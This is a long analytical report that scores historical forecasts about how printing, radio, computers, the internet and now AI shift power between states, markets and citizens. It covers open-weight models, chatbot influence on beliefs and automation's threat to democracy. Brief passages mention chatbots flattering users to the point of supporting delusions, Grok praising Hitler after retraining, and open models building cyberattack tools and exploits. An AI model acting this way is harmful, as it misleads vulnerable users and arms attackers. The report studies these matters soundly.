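In the early 1970s, some Californians wanted to take control of computers away from institutions. The People's Computer Company, a group near San Francisco that taught the public to program, complained in its first newsletter in 1972 that computers were mostly used "to control people instead of to free them". In 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair, a computer kit, for about $400. Some of them met at the Homebrew Computer Club, where Steve Wozniak showed the machine that became Apple's first product.

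Small computers let many more people write programs, keep accounts and publish. But large institutions bought them too, and kept their big machines. Winner argued in 1986 that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than owning a hang glider makes them a match for the U.S. Air Force. The market for operating systems, the software that runs the machines, also became very concentrated. An American court found in 1999 that Microsoft had supplied the operating system for more than 90 percent of Intel-compatible personal computers, the most common kind, in each of the previous ten years. Its share was still well above 80 percent with Apple's Macintosh included.

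Pool's *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) argued that freedom does best when many people own the means of communication, as with printing presses or small computers, and that central control is more likely when those means are scarce. The US government mostly left print alone but licensed broadcasters. Pool feared that as newspapers and letters moved onto electronic networks, officials would regulate them like radio, even though the shortage of channels that had justified licensing was disappearing.

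Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom Revisited* quotes the conclusion of Ithiel de Sola Pool's book *Technologies of Freedom*, which found grounds for hope in the "easy access, low cost, and distributed intelligence" of modern communication, provided that judges kept enforcing the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) quotes another part of the conclusion, in which Pool worries about the democratic urge to regulate evils. His forecast therefore depended on institutions as much as on machines. In 1997, the US Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to the internet when it struck down a federal ban on indecent material online.

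### The hopes of the 1990s

When the public discovered the internet, the mood was familiar to people who remembered the personal computer movement. "It's the early '80s again," Stewart Brand, who had founded an early online community, told the New York Times in 1995. The remark is in Elon University's database of early 1990s predictions, which holds 4,200 statements, according to the university's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Quotes of 1990-1995*. Because of its size, the database is a better source of typical forecasts than a list of famous quotations, though it still favors people whom journalists thought worth quoting.

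Todd Lappin's 1995 article in Wired opens with a 1924 speech by Herbert Hoover about the duty to put radio to good use, which readers might have mistaken for a politician's praise of the internet. Lappin pointed out that amateurs had once controlled radio but lost that control as it became popular. He asked what would happen if, in a decade or so, "mass marketeers" had overrun the internet with movies on demand and virtual shopping malls. Still, he thought the web might be the right technology where radio had not been.

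Cable television raised similar hopes in between. *Wired Words* compares the "cable revolution" that enthusiasts expected between 1968 and 1974 with the excitement about the "information highway" between 1992 and 1995. Others feared that computers would help the powerful. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review divides these critics into Orwellians, who thought a political elite would control communication, and Marxists, who thought an economic elite would.

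Lappin was asking a question, so we can't judge him right or wrong overall, but he was right that advertising would pay for much of the web. He didn't foresee that ordinary users, unlike radio listeners, would keep the ability to transmit. Billions of people now post every day through a few companies' services.

In Newsweek in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll answered "Baloney" to a list of hopes for the internet that included more democratic government, as Wondermark's *True Stuff* recounts. He also wrote that no computer network would change the way government works. The Rumpus' *The Web Isn’t Nirvana* (2015) counts that forecast as plainly wrong. Governments now collect taxes, watch suspects and answer critics online. Stoll's doubt that the internet would make government more democratic has held up much better.

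The most famous forecast came a year later from John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He was angry about the ban on indecency that the Supreme Court later struck down, and complained in the covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, that people could now face a $250,000 penalty for swearing online.

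Most of the declaration makes claims about rights, but one passage is a forecast. Barlow accused several governments, including those of China and the United States, of putting up guard posts at the borders of cyberspace. He thought these might work for a short time but would fail once digital media covered the world, which he expected soon. Near the end, he also conceded that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This was a large concession, because a government that can arrest a blogger or fine a cable company doesn't need any special authority over cyberspace.

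Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) reports that Barlow still believed the internet was moving toward independence, only slowly. Because that belief sets no deadline, it can't be proved wrong, unlike his original forecast about the guard posts.

| Forecast | Level of power | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: by the 1980s computers will recentralize companies and thin out the middle | Within organizations | Middle management grew for decades before many firms cut it; authority moved both up and down | Mixed |
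| People's Computer Company, 1972: computers can free people | None stated | People and institutions both got them | Too vague: no date |
| Pool, 1983: electronic media favor freedom if courts protect it | Between a state and its people | American courts mostly did; many other governments censor | Too vague: no date |
| Stoll, 1995: no network will change how government works | Between a state and its people | Networks changed policing, campaigns and public services | Wrong |
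| Barlow, 1996: governments' barriers online will soon stop working | Between a state and its people | China still blocks most of its people from many foreign sites | Wrong |

### How a network without a center got platforms

The internet splits each message into packets, and each machine along the way passes a packet to a neighbor closer to its destination. No single computer directs the traffic, and anyone who connects a server can offer a service to everyone else. But this design governs only how data travels, so it doesn't stop most people from visiting the same few sites.

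A messaging service with 10 users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 100 users can connect 4,950. Newcomers usually join the service their friends already use, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. Economists call this a network effect.

Network effects don't always produce a monopoly. Someone with a Gmail address can write to someone with a Yahoo address, so nobody has to choose the biggest email provider to reach people. A large service gains a lasting advantage only if it can refuse to exchange messages with smaller ones, as AT&T did when it denied independent telephone companies access to its long-distance lines in the early 1900s. In late 2025, under a European Union law, WhatsApp began letting Europeans exchange messages with users of two small rival apps. It is too early to know whether many people will use this option.

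Economies of scale also favor large companies. If a search company spends $1 billion a year copying and indexing the web, it spends $1,000 per user with a million users but $1 per user with a billion. A larger company also sees more searches, which help it learn what results people want.

A company that people must go through to reach others gains further power:

- **Search:** A website that Google ranks low may get few visitors. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the search engine that people get unless they change it. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive deals of this kind and told Google to share some data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser.
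- **Hosting:** Renting computers from a giant data center is usually cheaper and more reliable than running your own, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60 percent of that market. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services around the world.
- **App stores:** Most iPhone owners can install only what Apple allows. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of American immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it.

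The ICEBlock case shows how market concentration can strengthen a state. Officials would have struggled to find and pressure every person who passed on a sighting, but they needed to persuade only one company. The English crown gained a similar advantage in 1557, when it gave the London printers' guild control of the printing trade.

Gorbis (2026), who directs the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, recalls that she and many others expected connected technologies to distribute everything. She writes that some of this happened, but that the overall effect has been to centralize. This is one participant's judgment, not a measurement. She blames the economic and political system more than the technology. She is probably right that different rules would have left more competitors, as email suggests. But the cost of indexing the web would have favored large search companies under almost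 any rules.

Online platforms both spread and centralize power over what people believe. They let listeners speak, as Brecht wanted radio to do, so many more people can try to persuade the public. But a few companies decide whose words appear first on a billion screens, and they can make any speaker much harder to find.

### Phones, protests and trust

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied whether mobile phones, mostly basic ones for calls and texts, led to more protests in Africa between 1998 and 2012. Cities tend to have both better coverage and more protests, so they compared small areas within the same country and used lightning as an instrument for phone coverage. Lightning damages phone equipment, and areas with more of it got coverage later. When an area had no phones, lightning was unrelated to protests, which supports the method.

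Phones made a difference only in bad economic times. *Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The range reflects different ways of counting protests. The effect was larger in nondemocratic countries and where the government or other interests controlled traditional media. About half of the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

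The counts came from news reports, so phones may have raised them by helping reporters hear about protests that would have happened anyway. But surveys that asked Africans whether they had taken part in a protest gave very similar results, so better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Smartphones with 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video, affected more of the public. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions that got 3G at different times. As a second test, they used differences in how often lightning strikes, because frequent lightning slows the spread of 3G.

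In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to 3G over the decade. This increase in access lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. It did not change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, so 3G did not simply make people more pessimistic in general. People also became more aware of real corruption, and in the least corrupt countries 3G raised approval of the government.

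Governments can lose trust without losing power, but in Europe lower trust also led them to lose votes. Across 102 elections in 33 democracies, the decade's growth in 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists also lost votes when they were in government, so mobile internet helped voters punish whoever was in power. The article Guriev and colleagues published in 2021 reports the same main findings.

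### Why the guard posts held

Guriev and colleagues also found that 3G reduced trust in government only where the internet was uncensored. Where it was censored, more people went online, but their opinion of the government did not fall. Countries that censor differ from others in many ways, and people there may be less willing to tell a pollster what they think. Still, the result contradicts Barlow's expectation that the spread of digital media would defeat the censors.

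Research on China helps explain why censorship works even though some forbidden material gets through. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them. Harsh criticism of leaders was no more likely to be removed than praise. The censors mainly removed posts that might lead people to act together, whether or not they criticized the government. Citizens could therefore complain fairly freely but had trouble learning how many others were ready to act.

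For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at Beijing universities free software for getting past China's internet filter. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. But when the researchers also ran quizzes that rewarded students for reading such news, many kept reading after the rewards stopped, and their views of the government became more critical. A filter that people can get past can still work for decades if most of them don't know the value of what it blocks.

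Some governments shut down internet access. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A shutdown hurts banks and shops as well as protesters, and it can annoy people who had stayed out of politics. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days in January and February 2011, but protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak resigned nine days after service returned.

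### The same phone in the crowd and in the police file

Mobile phones help people organize protests, but they also leave a record of who attended. In January 2014, Ukrainians near clashes in Kyiv received a text message telling them they had been registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The sender only needed to know which phones were connected to nearby towers. Before mobile phones, the police would have had to recognize faces in the crowd or send informers.

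Platforms made such records easier to collect. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents describing a program through which the National Security Agency obtained users' data from nine companies, including Google, Facebook and Apple. The agency would have had far more trouble reading people's messages if they had been kept on many separate servers. All nine companies were American, so the concentration of the market also gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

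Protest may have become easier to start but harder to win. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that more nonviolent mass campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade on record. But fewer than 34 percent of those after 2010 succeeded, compared with about 65 percent in the 1990s. One explanation, from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), is that organizers of the American civil rights movement spent months arranging a march, and so built groups that could negotiate and change tactics. A crowd that gathers online within days may have no such group. Surveillance probably contributed too, and many of the weakest dictatorships had already fallen by 2010, which may also have lowered the success rate. Chenoweth's figures alone can't separate these causes.

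Nepal shows how quickly an online crowd can still win. On September 4, 2025, its government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people already angry about corruption marched in Kathmandu on September 8, and security forces killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then debated who should lead the country on Discord, a chat service made for gamers, where one group had more than 100,000 members. They favored Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on September 12. Discord, an American company, could have closed the group at any time.

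## How these precedents have been applied to AI, from 2021 to 2026

A crowd can bring down a government partly because the government needs police to obey orders and workers to keep the economy running. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argued that automation could end this dependence on people. Other writers have used the history of weapons, computers and the press to argue about who will control AI and how it will change what people believe. Some of their disagreements arise because they discuss power at different levels.

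### Rulers who need fewer people

States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. To explain the change, Garfinkel uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when refusing it would cost them more. In simplified form, they accept it if

r + b > t

Here r is the harm elites expect from revolts, strikes and refusals to fight if they reject democracy, b is what they gain from policies that voters want, such as public schools, and t is what they expect voters to take from them. In an invented example where r is 30, b is 20 and t is 40, elites accept democracy because r + b is 50, which is more than t.

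In this account, industrialization raised r, because people in cities could form crowds more easily and states came to rely on mass armies. It also raised b, because employers needed educated workers. It lowered t, because a car factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

Garfinkel thinks full automation could undo these changes. If machines did the work and the fighting, nobody could pressure a government by striking or refusing to serve, and automated forces might put down protests. Elites would gain little from educating people whose labor had no value. Voters living on welfare payments might also demand a large share of the wealth of people living on investments. If r fell to 5 and b to 0 while t rose to 60, elites would refuse.

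The argument holds only if automation is nearly complete. When machines take over only some jobs, demand for workers in the others often rises, and average wages have grown despite two centuries of partial automation. Garfinkel also suggests that t might fall, because elites in a vastly richer economy could lose half their wealth and still live better than they do now, so they might mind redistribution less.

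Garfinkel first estimated an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today, then lowered the estimate to 65 percent. Garfinkel calls the number mostly made up. The forecast assumes that people will still exist and largely govern themselves. Unlike almost all of the older forecasts, it specifies a direction, a level of power, a date and a probability, but nobody alive today will be able to check it.

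The number depends mainly on how rare democracy has been, which depends on which societies we count. One reader replied that many foraging bands made decisions together without rulers, so dictatorship may be the exception across human history. If the economy shapes politics, as Garfinkel suspects, thousands of years of farming kingdoms are also weak evidence about a society where machines do the work.

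Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and also concluded that automation threatens them. But von Knebel doubts one of Garfinkel's links, the fear of revolt, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar al-Qaddafi needed NATO air support. Gun ownership is a poor measure of this fear, though, since a general strike doesn't require guns. Von Knebel also concentrated on transitions that rulers started or helped, and leaving out revolutions probably makes fear of revolt look less important than it was.

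Some evidence links governments' need for soldiers to the expansion of voting rights. Von Knebel cites research showing that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But wars also topple governments and bring women into factories, so the timing alone doesn't show that rulers granted the vote in exchange for military service. Prussia and Russia conscripted men for decades without giving them much say in government. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both are still democracies. The need for soldiers may therefore have helped people win the vote in some countries without being necessary for them to keep it.

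The evidence about workers is weaker still. In the late nineteenth century, British and American employers came to depend on educated workers, which gave them a reason to accept mass schooling. But Von Knebel points out that the benefits of schooling take decades to arrive and go to every employer, so no single factory owner had much reason to give up power for it.

Researchers have much firmer evidence that rich countries are more likely to be democracies. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that high levels of economic development continue to sustain democracies. Automation should help by making countries richer if wealth itself protects democracy. But if wealth protects democracy because rich economies need many skilled workers, automation would remove that protection.

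Oil is a partial test of the explanation based on workers, because it can make a country rich without much work from its citizens. The Gulf monarchies have stayed authoritarian, which fits that explanation. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Automation might therefore do more to prevent new democracies than to end old ones.

Researchers disagree about how easily old democracies end. Von Knebel cites a finding that only a fifth of democracies that began moving toward autocracy avoided breakdown. *Why Democracies Survive* finds that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. The two findings are probably based on different definitions of backsliding.

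Von Knebel thinks the advantage democracies are most likely to lose is their better use of information. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, and AI might let a central government do so. Leavitt and Whisler made a similar argument about companies in 1958, but middle management then grew for decades. Von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is so recent that all these comparisons rest on small samples.

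### A tank or a musket

Garfinkel's argument would apply almost equally whether ten companies owned the machines or ten thousand did, since most people would still have lost the power to withhold their labor. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, was more concerned with the number of owners. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), he borrowed Orwell's rule about cheap and costly weapons and asked whether large language models are more like tanks or muskets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

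When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Stanley thought it looked like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and experts to build such a model. By August 2025 more companies could build models, and Stanley saw reasons to hope they would turn out more like muskets. Stanley published the first impression only after revising it, so we can't score it as a forecast. Still, the revision shows how briefly such a judgment may last. Orwell's rule stayed the same, but costs changed enough in under three years to make the answer unclear.

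Stanley proposed watching how many organizations can train a good model, whether people can run one on their own computers, and how openly developers share their work.

Training looked like the highest barrier to building top AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, argued that this barrier might come down because developers were gaining less from making the basic models bigger, and refining finished models for particular uses was becoming more important. Refining cost tens of millions of dollars at most, which many organizations can afford.

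The cost of the best models has kept rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The final run is only a small part of the expense. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of this on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

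Matching the best models of a few years ago has become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, but scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4. At GPT-4's cost per calculation, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $28 million. Followers save money because they can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Many more companies can therefore afford to follow, although leading the field is still about as expensive as Stanley feared in 2022.

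Some developers that trail the leaders may also be copying them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. If American companies stop this, trailing developers could find it harder to keep up.

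### Running a model at home

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The parameters are useful only to someone with a computer that can run them. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, describes how developers shrink models. They can store each parameter less precisely. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters, often with surprisingly little loss of quality. They can also use a large model to train a small one. By late 2024, a good laptop could run a model as capable as GPT-4.

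Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within about a year. But the best open models have grown very large. Tunguz (2026) lists Kimi K3, released in July, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, its parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A hospital or university could run such a model on rented servers, but a household would have to use a smaller one.

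Most households may not want to anyway. Stanley quotes Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, as saying that "people don't want to run their own servers." Anyone can set up an email server, yet most people use Gmail or one of a few other big services.

### How far behind the open models are

Stanley (2025) wrote in *Open vs. Closed* that it looked less and less likely that one organization would achieve a breakthrough that let it dominate, and that if one did, it would probably not keep the breakthrough to itself for long.

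So far this has held up. Epoch AI put open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025, and about four months behind in May 2026. Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute had estimated four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on published tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can train models on published questions, even by accident. It also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, so open models have stayed close behind but have not steadily narrowed the gap.

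These comparisons mostly use models that companies have released, but in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. According to the House committee, an American developer had found by September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead in this skill had lasted about five months.

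Stanley was partly right about open models catching up, but not because progress at the top stalled, which Stanley thought was one way it might happen. Open models stayed within months of competitors that were still improving quickly. GPT-5's release in August 2025 seemed to confirm that progress was slowing, but on Epoch AI's index, the best OpenAI models rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro the following April.

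Companies now use open models for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, but that by mid-2026 open models could handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. The House committee named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of American companies using Chinese models. They used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

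Revenue is much more concentrated than ability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue understates the Chinese firms' influence, because anyone can use their open models without paying them.

### Mainframes and personal computers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is less hopeful than Stanley. In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026) compares today's AI with the mainframes of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and tied to the military. He doubts that AI will shrink as computers did in the 1970s, because developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity. The few who can afford this might capture all the economic value. Barak thinks that concentration may be the "default path" but that people, institutions and legislators can choose a different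 one.

The comparison with the 1970s is closer than Barak suggests, because personal computers did not replace big machines. AI is also developing on both small and large machines. Laptops can now run models that would have led the field a couple of years ago, while the leading models need ever larger data centers.

How much the gap matters depends on the task. A tenant who needs help with a letter to a landlord gains just as much from a good small model whether or not a better one exists. But a bank defending itself against hackers needs a model at least roughly as good as theirs, and an investor who trades against a better model may lose money every time. Cheap models spread power mainly in tasks where people aren't competing directly, because even a four-month lead could decide a contest.

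Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, raises a different objection to the hope that small machines will free people. In May 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft announced a chip that lets a home computer run a model with 120 billion parameters, so that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) can work without the cloud. Stanger argues that even when an agent runs on the user's own computer, the company that made the agent still holds the power if it also writes the agent's permissions and can change them later.

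Stanger also worries about the history a user builds up with an assistant. Someone who has spent months correcting an assistant can't take those corrections to a rival, which makes it harder to leave. Her remedies include a right to move this history between providers, as people can move a phone number, and assistants that libraries and other local institutions would run under their own rules.

Her objection applies best to agents that a vendor controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it with open-source software can change the permissions, and nobody else can change them remotely. The developer still has some influence, because the model keeps the behavior it learned in training. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the model to discuss them. Few users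 could do such retraining themselves, and Stanley notes that it is unclear how thoroughly it works.

### Chatbots and shared beliefs

A few chatbots now answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, which could make those people's beliefs more alike. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes media that make people's sense of reality diverge, such as print and social media, from media that make it converge, such as American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts.

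Matthews expects chatbots to resemble the newscasts. Developers train their chatbots on much of the same text, and a chatbot that knows little about its users gives everyone much the same answer to a given question. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether she had been trying to run him over with her car. Although Elon Musk owns Grok, it answered no, which displeased many conservatives. Matthews got similar answers from Grok's main rivals.

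In The Argument, Jerusalem Demsas bases a related argument on who produces information. Social media let almost anyone publish, but only a few companies can train a leading model, and ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. In a 2025 study, people who saw an AI summary above their Google results were half as likely to click on a link. Demsas considers the objection that people can ask the same chatbot to argue for opposite conclusions. She answers that printers also produced conflicting books, but gatekeepers still controlled much of what printers could print.

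John Burn-Murdoch made the broadest version of this claim in the Financial Times in March 2026, in a passage quoted by the Language Log post *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He wrote that some media, including TikTok and the printing press, are "fundamentally democratising and polarising", while others, including radio, television and probably chatbots, favor elites and experts. In his comparison, Grok nudged people toward the center-right, and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left, so all four moved people away from the extremes.

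The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) calls this theory "crude technological determinism". It argues that people already in power absorb each new medium, as the English crown did with printing. The post also questions the data, because the far-left position on the scale was roughly Barack Obama's. UnHerd (2026) likewise calls the analysis "at best, questionable".

This objection is largely right about the history, since rulers did learn to use both print and radio. But the press probably helped the Reformation, which it could not have done if existing powers always took over a new medium. The objection also applies less to Demsas than to Burn-Murdoch, because she describes how print centralized as well as divided, and asks who will control AI.

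People can come to agree without anyone gaining power over them. In Dahl's terms, a chatbot's owner gains power over belief only if the owner can change what users think. Musk's experience suggests that this is possible but hard, though a more patient owner might do better. In 2025 his company tried to make Grok less "politically correct", and within days it was praising Hitler, so the company reversed many of the changes. Demsas reports that a later version still scored left of center in one analysis, but that the New York Times found it had moved right on government and the economy.

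Matthews also has doubts, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, sometimes to the point of supporting delusions. He suspects this happens mostly after long conversations. If so, the personal history that Stanger wants people to be able to carry with them could make their beliefs diverge again. None of these essays has evidence like Adena and colleagues' study of German radio. A fall in clicks shows that people are reading AI summaries, but not what they come to believe.

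In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) leave open whether AI will centralize or spread power. They compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and leaves most of it out. Models are most accurate on subjects that are common in their training data, so they may favor common views. But people could set up several models with different perspectives to debate one another. Farrell and colleagues expect the outcome to depend partly on institutions like those that developed around earlier technologies, such as libel law and peer review, which took sustained effort to build.

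They also argued that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. That argument has held up poorly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes, which no library catalog or newspaper could do. The comparison with print still helps with questions about belief, but systems that can do people's work also raise Garfinkel's questions about soldiers and workers.

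### One model at several levels

The same model could fulfill both Stanley's hope for cheap open models and Garfinkel's fear of automation. If every employer can download software that does an accountant's job, power spreads among companies because none has to pay a monopolist. But accountants lose bargaining power, perhaps sooner than if a single company had charged a high price for the software. Von Knebel mentions that cheap technology might help citizens against their governments by letting small groups get autonomous weapons, but terrorists could get them too.

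Demsas and Stanley both think that a few dominant chatbots would strongly influence what people believe. They disagree mainly about whether that influence would be welcome. Demsas sees a chance to rebuild a shared reality, though not necessarily a true one, while Stanley sees a danger of subtle censorship.

| Forecast | Level of power | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 2021: a smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years | Between a state and its people | Far too early to tell | Not due |
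| Von Knebel, 2026: automation could cost democracies their advantage | Between a state and its people | No country had automated most of its work or its army | Too vague: no date |
| Stanley, 2025: one organization is increasingly unlikely to dominate AI | Within markets | Open models were a few months behind | Too vague: no date, but right so far |
| Barak, 2026: AI may concentrate power unless people choose otherwise | Within markets, and between a state and its people | Costs at the top were rising | Too vague: no date |
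| Demsas, 2026: chatbots will have strong centralizing effects | Over what people believe | Hundreds of millions used the same few | Too vague: no date |
| Matthews, 2026: chatbots will bring people's sense of reality closer together | Over what people believe | Little direct evidence either way | Too vague: no date |

The House committee is concerned with power between states, which Stanley mostly set aside. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to make other countries dependent. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A Chinese model that lets an American start-up avoid OpenAI's prices could therefore also give China some influence over the United States.

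China's influence depends on what it could take away. If China cut off supply, a company could keep using the model it already has, as with solar panels, because nobody can recall a model from the company's servers. But it would lose access to the next version, and an old model soon becomes a disadvantage when the leaders are only months ahead. The company could switch to another supplier, but the committee warns that replacing a model can take months of work.

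## What the record implies for classifying AI capabilities

Most forecasts about AI and power are too vague to score, and the one with a date, Garfinkel's, can't be scored for a thousand years. People who have to decide now whether to speed up a capability can only look at how similar forecasts about older technologies turned out.

### The forecasts in one table

This report has so far discussed 35 forecasts of how technologies, from printing to AI, would affect the distribution of power. Seventeen lacked a direction, a level or a date, and Garfinkel's is not yet due, which leaves 17 that can be scored.

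| Technology | Forecast | Level of power | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Tyndale: a ploughboy will soon know more scripture than a clergyman | Over what people believe | By 1536, if genuine | Parliament barred laborers from reading the English Bible in 1543; the next king's government lifted the ban | Mixed |
| Firearms | Smith: one more campaign may make the American militia a match for British regulars | Between a state and its people | 1776 | A British army surrendered at Saratoga in 1777 | Right |
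| Firearms | Engels: arms spending will ruin the continental powers within a few years | Between a state and its people | 1877 | They kept paying until 1914 | Wrong |
| Mass armies | Engels: a general war will topple monarchs | Between a state and its people | Late 1880s | Three emperors fell in 1917 and 1918 | Right |
| Radio | Kaempffert: radio makes a scattered country think in unison | Over what people believe | 1924 | Networks reached most Americans, who still disagreed | Mixed |
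| Radio | Lowry: politics now belongs to the general public | Between a state and its people | 1924 | Voters followed politics directly; party leaders kept much of their control | Mixed |
| Radio | Harbord: home listening removes mob feeling | Over what people believe | 1929 | Broadcasters stirred up hatred in several countries | Wrong |
| Radio | Harbord: international radio will soon help bring lasting peace | Between states | 1929 | War began in 1939 | Wrong |
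| Nuclear weapons | Franck and colleagues: others may overcome the American lead in three or four years | Between states | 1945 | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Right |
| Nuclear weapons | Franck and colleagues: others may draw even in eight or ten years | Between states | 1945 | The Soviet Union was close in design, far behind in numbers | Mixed |
| Nuclear weapons | Orwell: two or three super-states will dominate and not bomb each other | Between states | 1945 | Two did, until 1991 | Right |
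| Nuclear weapons | Orwell: subject peoples will lose hope of revolt | Between a state and its people | 1945 | Most colonies became independent within 30 years | Wrong |
| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy: 10 to 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | Between states | 1960 | Five had tested a bomb | Wrong |
| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy: without a test ban, 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Between states | 1963 | At most seven | Wrong |
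| Computers | Leavitt and Whisler: computers will recentralize companies by the 1980s | Within organizations | 1958 | Authority moved both up and down | Mixed |
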